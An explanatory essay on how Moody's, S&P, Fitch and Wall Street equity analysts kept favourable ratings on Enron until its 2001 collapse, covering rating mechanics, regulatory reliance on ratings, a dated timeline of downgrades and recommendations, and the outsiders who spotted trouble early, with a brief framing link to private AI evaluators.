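# Credit Rating Agencies and Equity Analysts in the Enron Collapse, and What They Suggest About Private AI Evaluators

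## What were rating agencies and equity analysts supposed to do, and why did Enron need their approval?

Enron Corp., a Houston energy company, filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, then the largest company ever to do so in the United States. It had reported just over $100 billion in revenue for 2000 and employed about 20,600 people at year-end. Thousands of them lost their jobs and much of their retirement savings. Much of the inquiry that followed concerned gatekeepers, the private parties (auditors, boards, analysts, rating agencies) whose approval investors and regulators rely on.

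Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Equity analysts advise investors on which shares to buy. The three main agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, kept Enron's debt in the grades considered safe until four days before the bankruptcy, and most analysts at large Wall Street firms recommended its shares well into that autumn. The main account of both groups is the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a staff report based on the committee's hearings and on interviews with the agencies. Private organizations that test AI companies' models or review their safety claims are now in a somewhat similar position.

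### Ratings and recommendations

A bond is a loan that a company or public body, the issuer, sells in pieces to investors. Investors collect interest and get the principal back at the end, but receive nothing extra if the issuer does very well, so what matters most is whether the issuer will pay. A rating is an opinion on how likely that is. In *Testimony of John Diaz*, Diaz (2002), a managing director of Moody's, described ratings as a relative measure. Moody's expects the fewest defaults among bonds in its top grade and more in each grade below, but the actual default rate in each grade varies over time.

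Investors call ratings of BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's) or higher investment grade, and lower ratings speculative grade, or junk. One step on the scale is called a notch.

| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to A- | Aaa to A3 | Investment grade |
| BBB+ | Baa1 | Investment grade; Enron's rating from March 2000 to October 2001 |
| BBB | Baa2 | Investment grade |
| BBB- | Baa3 | Lowest investment grade |
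| BB+ and lower | Ba1 and lower | Speculative grade (junk) |

Enron therefore stood three notches above junk. At S&P and Fitch, a rating in the BBB range meant that the issuer could meet its commitments but that bad economic conditions might weaken it. Moody's had defined its equivalent since 1939 as a medium grade with some speculative characteristics. Ralph Pellecchia, Fitch's lead analyst on Enron, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs (*Rating the Raters*, 2002) that more than 60 percent of the companies his group covered had higher ratings than Enron. The agencies called Enron a sound credit but never a first-class one.

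The rating agencies' general record was good. According to the committee's staff, less than 1 percent of AAA bonds default over ten years or more, compared with about 20 percent of BB bonds, 35 percent of B bonds and 55 percent of CCC bonds over fifteen years. Since a rating is a claim about a class of borrowers, one default by an investment-grade issuer proves little about the method. But Diaz conceded that the market does not expect a very large issuer to default very shortly after holding an investment-grade rating.

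Share recommendations, unlike credit ratings, are judgments about whether shares are worth buying at today's price. Shareholders own whatever is left after the company pays its creditors, so the value of a share depends on future profits. Shares in a good company can still be a bad purchase if they cost too much. Broadly, "buy" means the analyst expects the shares to beat the market or to rise, usually within a year; "hold" or "neutral" means the analyst expects little change; and "sell" means investors should get rid of the shares.

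Each firm set its own terms, though, and the words could mislead. At Lehman Brothers, "strong buy" meant that the shares were expected to beat the market by 15 percent over the next year. At J.P. Morgan, "long-term buy" ranked below "buy" and meant that the shares were expected to keep their value or gain 10 percent. "Buy" was the top grade at some firms and only the third at others. *Beachheads And Breakouts* (Garcia and Rice, 2000), a brokerage report that opened its firm's coverage of Enron, rated the company "buy", the second of five grades (strong buy, buy, hold, underperform, sell). The shares then cost about 48 times the two analysts' forecast of that year's profit per share, a price that is hard to justify without years of fast growth.

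Analysts rarely used the lowest ratings on these scales. Many firms stopped covering a troubled company instead of publishing a "sell" rating. The staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs described the rating terms as often more euphemism than dependable advice.

A rating agency and an equity analyst could reasonably disagree about the same company. As Senator Fred Thompson said at the ratings hearing, a share price can fall for many reasons that don't affect the company's ability to pay its debts. In Enron's case the two judgments overlapped more than usual, because both depended on how much the company actually earned and owed.

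### Who the analysts were

Most of the analysts in the Enron case were sell-side analysts, who work for brokerages and investment banks and publish their recommendations. Buy-side analysts work for the institutions that invest the money, such as mutual funds and hedge funds, and advise their own employers. Independent analysts work for firms that have no investment-banking business and earn their money from subscriptions and retainers, or from commissions on trades that pass through another brokerage.

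A sell-side analyst typically followed several companies in one industry, joined their conference calls, attended on-site presentations and got to know the managers. The analyst then wrote a report assessing the business, often with a target price and a forecast of earnings per share. Clients of the analyst's firm could read the full report, while everyone else mostly got the recommendation, forecast and target price from the internet or financial television. The committee's staff wrote that the analysts who regularly covered a company were among the people who knew its operations best, apart from its own officers, directors and auditors.

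### How an agency arrived at a rating

The three agencies worked similarly. Each assigned a company to a lead analyst, who usually worked with a junior colleague and covered perhaps 10 to 30 companies; Pellecchia covered 14. The lead analyst read press and industry reports and the company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The analyst also met the company's managers occasionally and visited its facilities. The analysis centered on how comfortably the cash the company generated would cover what it owed.

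The agencies relied mainly on public documents, but they also asked companies for private information: cash flow forecasts, a breakdown of cash flow by line of business, and a full list of significant liabilities, including any left off the balance sheet. They could ask for more than other outsiders could, because Regulation FD, an SEC rule from 2000, barred companies from giving material information to selected outsiders but exempted rating agencies. The rule did not require companies to answer the agencies' requests.

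The lead analyst then proposed a rating to a committee of 4 to 12 people, which voted. At Fitch, at least five members had to vote. The agencies kept the deliberations and the members' names confidential. Before announcing a new or changed rating, the agency normally told the company, which could object; S&P called this an appeal. The agency settled an appeal within a day or two, and S&P said it rarely changed a rating as a result. After that, a committee might meet to discuss the company once every 12 to 18 months. Between meetings, the lead analyst could warn the public that a rating might change by putting it "on watch" or "on review", without convening the committee.

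The company supplied part of the evidence, paid the fee, and heard the result early, so it was involved at nearly every stage of the rating. Enron used this access to campaign for a better rating from the autumn of 1999. In March 2000, after reviewing information that the company supplied, Moody's raised Enron's rating by one notch to Baa1. S&P and Fitch left their ratings where they had been for years.

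### How ratings came to carry legal weight

John Moody published the first ratings in 1909, for railroad bonds, when investors relied mostly on bankers and the financial press for information. Poor's followed in 1916, Standard in 1922 and Fitch in 1924. Standard and Poor's merged in 1941. For two decades ratings were guidance that investors could ignore.

Bank regulators changed that in the 1930s. The Federal Reserve began using ratings to judge how safe its member banks' investments were. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, adopted them in 1931. At first a bank could hold bonds rated below investment grade if it marked down their value, but the Comptroller later barred national banks from investing in them. States wrote similar rules for their own banks, pension funds and insurance companies.

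The next large step came after the railroad Penn Central defaulted in 1970 on bonds that no agency had rated, and investment firms took unexpected losses. In 1975 the SEC adopted a new capital rule for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for themselves or for customers. These firms must keep enough assets to back their customers' money, and the rule sets how much each asset counts toward that requirement. A junk bond takes a larger discount, or "haircut", than an investment-grade corporate bond, so a dealer that holds junk bonds needs more capital.

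The rule counted only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO, a term the SEC never formally defined. An agency that wanted the status applied to the SEC's staff, who reviewed its standing in the market, its staffing and its procedures, and sent a letter if they were satisfied. Once it had the letter, the agency did not have to reapply. Seven firms had obtained the status by 2002, but mergers had reduced them to Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch.

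Other lawmakers then adopted the term. By 2002, at least 8 federal statutes, 47 federal regulations and over 100 state laws and regulations referred to NRSRO ratings. Most concerned banks, insurers and securities, but some governed which highway projects could get federal funding or which schools could take part in a student-aid program.

By then institutions held about 95 percent of corporate bonds and employed their own analysts, so they hardly needed the agencies' opinion as information. The agencies maintained that their standing still depended on investors' willingness to accept their judgment. Jonathan Macey, a law professor at Cornell, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that regulation had created an artificial demand for that judgment. Whichever view is closer to the truth, the legal uses of ratings meant that a downgrade had an effect even if investors learned nothing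 new from it. A fund's analysts might have lost faith in a bond months earlier, but the rules on what the fund could buy or count as capital applied only when an agency lowered the rating.

### Why Enron could not do without investment grade

Enron started with pipelines and power plants and still owned both in 2000, but by then its growth came from trading. Its wholesale business bought and sold contracts to deliver gas, electricity and other commodities. In late 1999 it opened EnronOnline, a website where customers could see its prices and trade immediately. Enron's gas volumes in the United States nearly doubled in 2000.

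Enron was itself a party to every trade on EnronOnline, buying from each seller and selling to each buyer, whereas a stock exchange only matches them. Suppose a utility agreed to buy gas from Enron at a fixed price for five years, and the price of gas then rose. The contract would now be valuable to the utility, but only if Enron was still around to deliver. Anyone who signed a long contract with Enron was therefore in effect lending to it. Enron's *Form 10-K* (2001), its annual report to the SEC for 2000, listed $19.9 billion of liabilities on contracts of this general kind, nearly twice its $10.2 billion of ordinary debt, and $21.0 billion of assets on similar contracts. The assets and liabilities roughly balanced, as a dealer's should, but a dealer also has to settle trades every day. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee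 on Investigations, explained that Enron needed large lines of credit to do this.

Enron also spent more than it took in. In 1998 and 1999 together, its operations brought in $2.9 billion of cash while its investments used $7.5 billion, and lenders and investors supplied most of the difference. (These are Enron's own figures, and it announced in April 2002 that its financial statements were unreliable.) New power plants and communications networks typically produced little cash or profit for one to three years. According to an October 2000 presentation to the board's finance committee, Enron had little cash flow to carry more debt and too little profit to issue more shares without diluting earnings. More borrowing would also have endangered its credit rating.

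Enron responded by selling assets, or shares in them, and booking the proceeds as income. Outside buyers were scarce, so Enron sold many of the assets to off-balance-sheet entities, which were partnerships and trusts whose debts it left out of its own accounts. By the October 2000 presentation, these entities held about $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets. Some of the buyers were the LJM partnerships, which Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, set up and ran with the board's approval. Their deals with Enron were therefore related-party transactions, meaning deals between a company and its own insiders. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Enron was trying to lower its reported debt and smooth its earnings to meet the rating agencies' criteria.

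For an ordinary company, losing investment grade is expensive but usually survivable. Diaz told the senators that, as far as he could recall, 16 to 20 percent of companies in the first category below investment grade default within ten years. A downgraded manufacturer pays more interest but keeps selling its goods. Enron was more exposed because its wholesale customers were also its creditors. If they doubted that Enron would be able to deliver, they could demand collateral or trade with someone else, just as lenders were becoming wary and the bond rules were shutting out many institutional buyers. Enron would then have needed far more cash to settle its contracts and had fewer ways to raise it. Some of its financing agreements also contained rating triggers, which made debt fall due after a downgrade. Enron disclosed this dependence in general terms in its 10-K, where it called its investment-grade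 status "critical to the success of its wholesale businesses" and to its access to cash, and added that management expected to keep it.

No law required Enron to get "buy" recommendations, but it had reasons to care about its share price. It had backed the debt of one affiliate, Whitewing, with $1.4 billion of its own stock, and its 10-K disclosed contracts that allowed early settlement if the shares fell below set prices between $28.20 and $55. Favorable recommendations presumably helped support the share price, though how much is doubtful, since the shares fell from $84 to about $25 in the first nine months of 2001 while nearly every major analyst kept recommending them.

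## What did they say, week by week, as Enron failed?

In the first week of August 2001, 13 of 15 sell-side analysts who covered Enron told investors to buy its shares. By mid-October, all 15 did. The three rating agencies did not change Enron's credit rating until October 29. They then lowered it one or two notches at a time until November 28, when all three cut it deep into junk.

The data firm Thomson Financial supplied the recommendation counts below to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. A dash means the committee gave no figure for that day.

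| Date in 2001 | Event | Share price | Moody's | S&P | Fitch | "Buy" or "strong buy", of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | A week before Enron's chief executive resigns | – | Baa1 | BBB+ | BBB+ | 13 |
| October 17 | *Wall Street Journal* reports on Fastow's partnerships | – | Baa1 | BBB+ | BBB+ | 15 |
| October 22 | Enron discloses an SEC inquiry | $20.65 | Baa1 | BBB+ | BBB+ | – |
| October 24 | Fastow leaves as chief financial officer | $16.41 | Baa1 | BBB+ | BBB+ | 12 |
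| October 29 | Moody's downgrades Enron | – | Baa2 | BBB+ | BBB+ | – |
| October 31 | Enron discloses that the SEC inquiry is now a formal investigation | $13.90 | Baa2 | BBB+ | BBB+ | 10 |
| November 1 | S&P downgrades Enron | – | Baa2 | BBB | BBB+ | – |
| November 5 | Fitch downgrades Enron by two notches | – | Baa2 | BBB | BBB- | – |
| November 8 | Enron restates its earnings back to 1997 | $8.41 | Baa2 | BBB | BBB- | 10 |
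| November 9 | Enron and its rival Dynegy announce a merger | – | Baa3 | BBB- | BBB- | – |
| November 28 | The merger collapses | $0.61 or just over $1 | B2 | B- | CC | 4 |
| December 2 | Enron files for bankruptcy | – | B2 | B- | CC | 1 |

### August to mid-October

Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's chief executive, resigned without warning on August 14, and the chairman, Kenneth Lay, took the job back. Four of the analysts, none of whom changed his recommendation, later explained their reactions under oath at a February hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, published as *The Watchdogs Didn't Bark* (2002). Curt Launer of Credit Suisse First Boston said he had asked Skilling on a conference call whether more disclosures about Enron's finances were likely, and Skilling had answered that there was nothing to disclose and that the company was in great shape. Anatol Feygin of J.P.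 Morgan and Richard Gross of Lehman Brothers thought Enron had enough good managers to replace Skilling, and Gross recalled that two senior executives had left abruptly in the 1990s without lasting harm. Raymond Niles of Salomon Smith Barney stayed positive, provided that no further disclosures followed.

Investors were already speculating that Enron might have to restate past earnings. On September 10 Launer wrote that there was "no truth" to the speculation, citing his own analysis, Enron's recent filings and talks with its management. Enron restated its earnings two months later.

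In an October 3 report, partly reproduced in the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*, Goldman Sachs conceded that investors had "virtually given up" on Enron and that Enron's managers had declined to be specific about its finances. Goldman still "strongly" repeated its favorable rating and set a target price of $48, almost double the price of about $25 at the end of September. It expected the coming third-quarter results to restore some of Enron's credibility.

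### The third-quarter results

Moody's and S&P learned what was in those results almost two weeks before the public did. In early October, Enron's assistant treasurer told both agencies that the company would write off about $1 billion of bad investments and reduce shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. This surprised Moody's, because Enron had assured it only weeks earlier that no writeoff was coming. Around October 12, after hearing that both agencies were considering a downgrade, Lay called them and promised to sell assets to strengthen the balance sheet.

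On October 16, Enron reported a loss of $618 million for the quarter, but also a 35 percent increase in its core business, and the shares rose 2 percent that day. In most of their arguments over the next two weeks, analysts treated energy trading as the real company and the writeoffs and partnerships as a temporary distraction. Niles wrote that the charges had nothing to do with the core trading business and kept his "buy" rating. Gross told investors to find a little courage and buy aggressively, since "the end of the world is not at hand".

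Moody's probably gave a mild public warning the day before the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story of Fastow's partnerships. Diaz of Moody's told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that Moody's had put Enron on review for a possible downgrade on October 16, the day of the results. The committee's staff said the agencies acted only in the last week of October, when Enron was about to exhaust its credit lines. But other evidence supports Diaz. When Moody's downgraded Enron on October 29, it said in its press release that it was *keeping* the ratings under review, and Niles testified that he had raised the Moody's review as a concern in a report of October 19.

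All 15 analysts still recommended the shares on the day of that story. Launer wrote on October 19 that Enron had fully disclosed the LJM partnerships, that its board, auditors and lawyers had examined them properly, and that the bad feeling would fade. Niles was more worried, and warned in two reports that day that the off-balance-sheet entities might lead to further writeoffs of unknown size. On Monday, October 22, Enron disclosed that the SEC was asking about the partnerships, and the shares fell 20 percent. *Analysts in the hot seat* (La Monica, 2002) reports that Niles repeated his "buy" the same day.

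### What the four analysts wrote in late October

Enron replaced Fastow on October 24. By then three of the 15 analysts no longer recommended the shares. Carol Coale of Prudential was among those who stopped recommending them that day, and she was the first Wall Street analyst to tell investors to sell. She said it was hard to recommend a company whose managers would not disclose the facts.

Gross had a similar complaint but kept his "strong buy". In his last report on Enron, written after its conference call, he said the company had given an "inadequate defense of its balance sheet", as La Monica reported, and acknowledged that it was running short of cash. He later told the committee's staff that he could not reconsider the rating after late October, because Lehman was advising Dynegy on the merger and had brought him in to help. His "strong buy" therefore stayed in the November counts,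 though it is weak evidence of what he thought by then.

Feygin lowered his rating one step on October 24, from "buy" to "long-term buy". He wrote that investors were justified in being reluctant to buy the shares and that an appearance of impropriety had hurt the price. On October 25, the day after Enron removed Fastow, he added that J.P. Morgan had "full faith in the propriety of Fastow's involvement" with the partnerships. Feygin told the senators that a "long-term buy" did not mean the shares would be a good investment in the near term. That is hard to reconcile with J.P. Morgan's own definition of the rating, under which the shares should at least have kept their value over the following year.

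On October 25, Niles estimated a 10 to 15 percent chance that doubts about Enron's finances would begin to damage its commercial operations, and he changed the risk label on his "buy" from "high risk" to "speculative". On October 26, with the shares at $15.40, he cut the recommendation to "neutral" and wrote that the worst case had become more likely, though he still thought growth was the most likely outcome. He put the odds of damage far too low, but of the four he came closest to describing how Enron would fail, since its trading partners' loss of confidence led to its collapse.

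Launer stayed optimistic the longest. On October 29 he wrote again that Enron would not have to restate its earnings, and that its credit ratings and balance sheet were unlikely to get much worse. Enron had just drawn $3 billion, the last of its available credit, and Moody's downgraded it the same day.

The four recommendations look worst when compared with the share price. An investor who followed Gross's advice on October 24 paid about $16.41 a share. By November 29 the price was 36 cents, a loss of about 98 percent in five weeks.

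### The first downgrades and S&P's assurances

Enron worried all three agencies when it emptied its credit lines, because this meant it was having trouble selling commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies use for everyday cash. On October 25 S&P changed its outlook on Enron to negative and Fitch put the company on watch for a downgrade, but neither lowered its rating. Fitch gave a good warning that Enron would find it harder to raise money and run its business if investors and trading partners kept losing confidence. Pellecchia (2002) quoted this warning to the senators in *Statement of Ralph G. Pellecchia*.

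Moody's downgraded Enron by one notch, to Baa2, on October 29. Its press release cited Enron's shrinking access to cash and the reduction in its equity, but did not mention the SEC's inquiry or the allegations behind it.

That same day Todd Shipman, S&P's lead analyst on Enron, said on the financial channel CNNfn that Enron's chances of keeping roughly its current rating were "excellent in the long term". He described the partnerships as "something that's really in the past". Three days later S&P cut the rating by one notch to BBB and put it on watch for another cut, but said Enron had enough cash to get through the uncertainty.

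On November 2 S&P held a conference call that anyone could join. Shipman and his supervisor, Ronald Barone, both spoke. Barone had been S&P's primary Enron analyst until early 2000, according to *Testimony of Ronald M. Barone* (Barone, 2002). He told the callers that S&P had "a great deal of confidence" that no more surprises were coming. Shipman said that S&P knew of all Enron's obligations. Barone said it would take a little more time before everyone could be sure nothing else was "lurking out there", but he thought it very unlikely that anything was.

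In March 2002 Senator Joseph Lieberman, chairman of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, asked Barone what this confidence had rested on. Barone answered that Enron's new president and new chief financial officer had told S&P they would be surprised to find anything further. They had also said that Enron's internal investigation was unfinished, and Barone confirmed that Enron officials had said they did not know what else was out there. S&P had based its public assurance on a hopeful guess by managers who were still investigating. Six days after the call, Enron restated more than four years of earnings, and later in November it disclosed a $690 million obligation that none of the agencies had known about.

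On November 5, Fitch lowered Enron's rating to BBB-, one notch above junk. It cited the SEC's investigation as a further uncertainty but said Enron "should be able to manage through this challenging environment". It reasoned partly that the core businesses had performed strongly and predictably, a judgment that depended on the accounts the SEC was investigating.

### The merger weeks

Enron's November 8 restatement cut its past earnings by more than $500 million, about a fifth of what it had reported for the period. The shares stood at $8.41, and the ten analysts who still recommended them kept their recommendations. Feygin reasoned that the restatement barely affected the results for the first nine months of 2001.

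The next day Enron and Dynegy announced their merger. Dynegy would pay about $9 billion in stock and the oil company ChevronTexaco would put in $1.5 billion of cash, according to Fox News' *Rise and Fall of Enron*. After a day of calls from bankers, Moody's lowered its rating to Baa3, and S&P lowered its rating to BBB-. All three agencies now rated Enron one step above junk. Fitch changed its watch from "negative" to "evolving", which meant the rating could move either way.

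The agencies told the committee's staff that from this point only the merger kept Enron's rating above junk. They said much the same in public at the time. S&P stated that the rating would probably fall below investment grade if the merger failed. Fitch said on November 9 that it would expect to downgrade Enron to a "highly speculative" grade in that case, and added that the terms for ending the deal made its completion uncertain. Pellecchia recounted that on November 21 Fitch called Enron's financial condition without a merger "untenable". The agencies' press releases in these weeks were much more informative than the rating alone.

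The analysts also counted on the merger. Niles, who still rated Enron "neutral", wrote on November 14 that he expected the merger to raise the share price. Launer testified that even in late November he thought Enron could survive with new capital, full disclosure of its debts and slower growth.

On November 28 the agencies heard that the revised terms gave Dynegy more ways to leave the merger and that the banks would add no more cash. Moody's cut Enron five notches to B2, and S&P cut it six to B-. Fitch cut it to CC, which meant default was probable. Barone testified that S&P acted before Dynegy publicly called off the merger, and Feygin also placed the downgrade first.

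Four analysts still had a "buy" or "strong buy" on Enron that day. Launer lowered his to "hold" on November 29, and J.P. Morgan stopped covering the company. Enron and 13 affiliates filed for bankruptcy on December 2 (Anderson 2003, *Enron*). On that date, two of the 15 firms rated the shares a "sell", seven a "hold" and one a "buy". The "buy" was apparently Lehman's, since Gross's frozen "strong buy" stood until he dropped coverage on December 7. The other five firms had presumably stopped covering Enron.

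### What the ratings implied about default

The committee's staff gave no default rate for the BBB grades, but it should be lower than the 16 to 20 percent over ten years that Diaz recalled for the category just below. Even a 20 percent rate, spread evenly over ten years, is 2 percent a year, or less than a 1 in 4,000 chance of default in the four days between Enron's last investment-grade rating and its bankruptcy.

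That comparison is somewhat unfair to the agencies, because from November 9 their ratings depended on whether the merger with Dynegy went through. Suppose Enron had only a 50 percent chance of default if the merger failed, a more favorable assumption than Fitch's CC rating implied. The merger then needed at least a 60 percent chance of completion to keep the overall risk of default to 20 percent, and a higher chance to bring that risk down to a true investment-grade level. Diaz testified that once the parties made it harder for Dynegy to walk away, Moody's judged the merger likely to go through. Fitch saw an unusually high risk that it would fail but kept the rating at BBB-. A bond rule based only on letter ratings treated Enron like any other company at the bottom of investment grade.

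A merger doesn't explain the ratings before November. By the end of October, Enron had lost its chief financial officer, used up its credit lines and come under formal SEC investigation, yet S&P and Fitch still rated it three notches above junk.

### How reliable the record is

The committee's staff closely investigated the SEC's dealings with Enron, but not those of the analysts and agencies. They called their account of both groups a broad summary, drawn from the two hearings, the interviews before them and public sources. The dates and wording of published reports and press releases are therefore fairly reliable. The reasons given for them are much less so, because they come mostly from people defending their own work months after the bankruptcy. The staff picked four prominent analysts to testify, so their reports may not be typical of all 15.

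The counts involve some judgment too. Thomson Financial's list included the largest firms but not every firm that covered Enron, and the chart at the hearing sorted each firm's own rating terms into five grades. Senator Thompson cited a slightly different tally for early October, in which 15 of 16 analysts said "buy" or "strong buy" and one said "hold".

Sources also disagree on a few dates and prices:

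- **The August conference call:** Launer dated it August 15, while a senator read from a transcript of a call on August 14.
- **The share price on October 19:** Niles recalled more than $32, but the 20 percent drop to $20.65 on the next trading day implies about $26.
- **The merger announcement:** The staff report gives both November 8 and November 9. Feygin and Pellecchia both said November 9.
- **The $690 million obligation:** The staff report dates its disclosure to November 19, and Fox News to November 20.
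- **The share price on November 28:** Lieberman said just over $1, while Famous Trials, a website on court cases, gives $0.61.

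## Who saw trouble earlier, and what did they have that the others lacked?

Several outsiders concluded from Enron's public filings that its shares were overpriced, one of them a year before the bankruptcy. They had only information that Wall Street analysts could also read, whereas the major rating agencies could ask Enron for private figures as well. The best documented are James Chanos, a fund manager who bets on falling shares; Bethany McLean, a reporter at *Fortune* magazine; Off Wall Street, a research firm; and Egan-Jones, a small rating agency. Howard Schilit, an accounting specialist, read the filings only after the bankruptcy. Any explanation of why the analysts and those agencies failed must also account for how these outsiders succeeded.

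| Who | When | Judgment | Who paid them | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanos | November 2000 | Shares overpriced | Clients of his fund | Profit if the shares fell |
| McLean | March 2001 | Shares possibly overpriced, accounts nearly impenetrable | *Fortune* | A good story |
| Three investment newsletters | March or April 2001 | Sell | Presumably subscribers | Renewed subscriptions |
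| Off Wall Street | May 2001 | Shares worth $30, not almost $60 | Clients who bought its research | Repeat business |
| Egan-Jones | June 2001, then junk in October | Credit weakening | About 400 firms, mainly investors and brokers | Repeat business, and a case for NRSRO status |
| Schilit | February 2002 | Filings full of warnings | Institutional subscribers | Publicity for his firm |

### The short seller's arithmetic

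Chanos ran Kynikos Associates, a New York firm that managed over $1 billion and specialized in short selling. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back more cheaply before returning them. If the price rises instead, the potential loss is unlimited. In February 2002 Chanos told a U.S. House committee that a friend had pointed him to a newspaper article in October 2000 about how energy traders booked their profits.

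When Enron signed a long-term contract, it estimated the profits over the contract's whole life and immediately reported their present value. Suppose its managers expected a ten-year gas contract to earn $10 million a year. After discounting, they could report most of the $100 million total in the quarter they signed, before the customer had paid much. A more optimistic forecast of gas prices increased the profit they could report that quarter. If the forecast proved too optimistic, Enron would have to reverse some of that profit, and in Chanos's experience, companies in that position made up the difference by signing new and bigger deals.

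Chanos then read Enron's 1999 annual report. Even with this generous accounting, Enron earned only about 7 percent before tax on its capital, the money that lenders and shareholders had put in. He thought Enron's cost of capital, the return its investors could expect elsewhere for the same risk, was higher, probably closer to 9 percent. Companies record interest to lenders as an expense, but not the return that shareholders require, so a company can report a profit every year even though its investors would have done better elsewhere.

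Fortune's *Is Enron Overpriced* (2001), McLean's article, put Enron's debt at $13 billion in September 2000, about half of its capital, so its total capital was roughly $26 billion. A 7 percent return on that capital is $1.8 billion a year, about $500 million less than the $2.3 billion needed to cover a 9 percent cost of capital. If Enron had gone on earning $1.8 billion a year forever without growing, an investor who required a 9 percent return would have paid about $20 billion for the whole business ($1.8 billion divided by 0.09). Subtracting the $13 billion of debt would have left $7 billion for the shareholders.

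The stock market valued Enron's shares at around $60 billion in February 2001 (McLean 2001, *Why Enron Went Bust*). By the same simple calculation, Enron would have needed to earn about 25 percent on its capital to justify that price. Growth would lower the required return, but only if the new projects earned more than 9 percent. Skilling was telling analysts that the new businesses would earn about 25 percent in the long run, so a buyer at that price was relying heavily on his forecast.

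None of this was evidence of fraud. The calculation uses Enron's reported profits, and it would hold even if every number were accurate. A company can earn little on its capital because it has just built power plants that will make money later, or because its managers chose bad projects. The 9 percent was also only an estimate. Staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs likewise warned in a footnote that signs of an overvalued share may or may not be signs of fraud. When Chanos sorted the companies he bet against in his written statement, he put Enron with those that overstated their earnings, not with those that had a flawed business plan or those engaged in outright fraud.

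Chanos had other worries that were closer to the causes of Enron's collapse. He and his colleagues repeatedly read the footnotes on related-party transactions but could not work out how the transactions affected Enron's finances. They found it odd that an Enron executive ran entities set up to trade with Enron. Senior executives were also selling a lot of their own shares. Enron was telling analysts that its business in broadband, or internet capacity, could be worth $20 to $30 a share, after shares in other companies in that industry had collapsed. Chanos started shorting Enron in November 2000 and increased the bet when Skilling resigned the following August.

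### Others who read the filings

Sherman (2002), in *Enron: Uncovering the Uncovered Story*, reported that Chanos tipped McLean off in February 2001, so her article was not a wholly separate discovery. But she added a good deal of her own. Enron's shares traded at about 55 times its past year's earnings, against 17 times for Goldman Sachs, although Goldman earned 27 percent on its shareholders' money and Enron 13 percent. In the first nine months of 2000, Enron's operations produced only $100 million of cash, and without $410 million in tax breaks from employees' stock options they would have used more cash than they produced.

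She also asked people how Enron made its money. Shipman of S&P laughed and said, "If you figure it out, let me know." Pellecchia of Fitch replied, "Do you have a year?" Both men were joking with a reporter and may have understood more than they let on. But their agencies rated Enron three notches above junk at the time, and neither changed its rating for another seven months.

Off Wall Street examined the business itself more closely. In its report of May 6, 2001, it argued that trading profits were shrinking even as trading revenue grew, because energy markets were becoming calmer and easier to trade in. It noticed that Enron had sold unused optical cable to a related party, which added 4 cents a share to the previous quarter's earnings and let Enron beat analysts' forecasts. It thought Enron was turning to such deals as ordinary profits became harder to make. In August it added that Enron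 was counting money from asset sales as income and would not say how much, so outsiders could not tell lasting profits from one-time gains.

The newsletters are weaker evidence. Forbes.com found that six of eight independent investment newsletters had recommended selling Enron before November 2001, but only three had done so by April. The Senate committee's staff reported the count but not the newsletters' reasons, and a newsletter that recommended selling any falling stock would do well by this measure.

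Schilit's testimony was the most striking, but his reading of Enron's filings is the weakest evidence here because by then everybody knew where to look. He told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that he had spent one hour with the filings the night before the hearing and filled three pages with warnings, such as "$1 billion of related party revenue". His firm, the Center for Financial Research and Analysis, had been selling warnings about unusual accounting since 1994 and had no investment bank to please, but it had not covered Enron before the collapse.

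### How the bulls answered

Wall Street's analysts knew these arguments. Launer testified that institutional investors had raised Off Wall Street's points with him, and that he had found them relatively easy to answer with his own work. In May 2001 a reporter for TheStreet.com showed the Off Wall Street report to another analyst who favored Enron. The analyst replied that Off Wall Street misunderstood energy markets, but he agreed that the related-party deals were inappropriate. David Fleischer of Goldman Sachs told McLean that calling Enron a black box was like calling Michael Jordan one just because nobody knew what he would score each quarter. He also complained in the same article about how little information Wall Street had.

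Starting in January 2001, Chanos invited analysts to his office to talk about Enron. He recalled that many of them conceded there was no way to analyze the company and called it a "trust me" story. Launer and Niles confirmed that they had met him, but neither testified to having such doubts, and both said they had believed in the core trading business. Both sides had reasons to remember the meetings as they did, and nobody seems to have produced notes.

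Enron could raise its reported earnings by selling assets when it chose. An analyst at UBS Warburg praised this as "an enormous earnings vehicle", but Andre Meade of Commerzbank worried that Enron was selling off its assets and presenting the proceeds as recurring revenue, and he rated the shares a "hold". So sell-side analysts could publish such doubts, although few did.

After the bankruptcy, the main defense was that Enron had deceived everyone. Niles told the senators that analysts assume certified financial statements are accurate, and that Enron's were not. That explains why he and the others missed the hidden losses, but Chanos had worked from the same statements, and the shares already looked expensive on those figures. Accurate accounts would have shown a return on capital even lower than 7 percent, because Enron had inflated its profits and hidden some of its debt.

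### The hindsight objection

People are more likely to remember the skeptics who were right than those who were wrong. Chanos told the House committee that short sellers or journalists had unmasked almost every major financial fraud of the previous ten years, but he did not say how often short sellers had bet against sound companies. Judging his skill would require the full list of shares that Kynikos bet against. Late 2000 was also a good time to bet against almost any expensive shares, since technology stocks were already falling.

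Short sellers have the opposite bias to an analyst whose bank wants a company's business. Chanos already held his position when he talked to the analysts and to McLean, and he presented Enron at an investor conference in February 2001, after which total bets against the company began to rise. His stake was a reason to check his arithmetic, which anyone with the annual report could do, but not much of a reason to ignore it. He was also taking a risk, since the shares stayed between about $70 and $80 for the first four months of his bet.

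McLean has been modest about what she saw. Talking Biz News quotes her as saying she was "as naive as the rest of us" and would never have believed then that Enron would go under by the end of the year.

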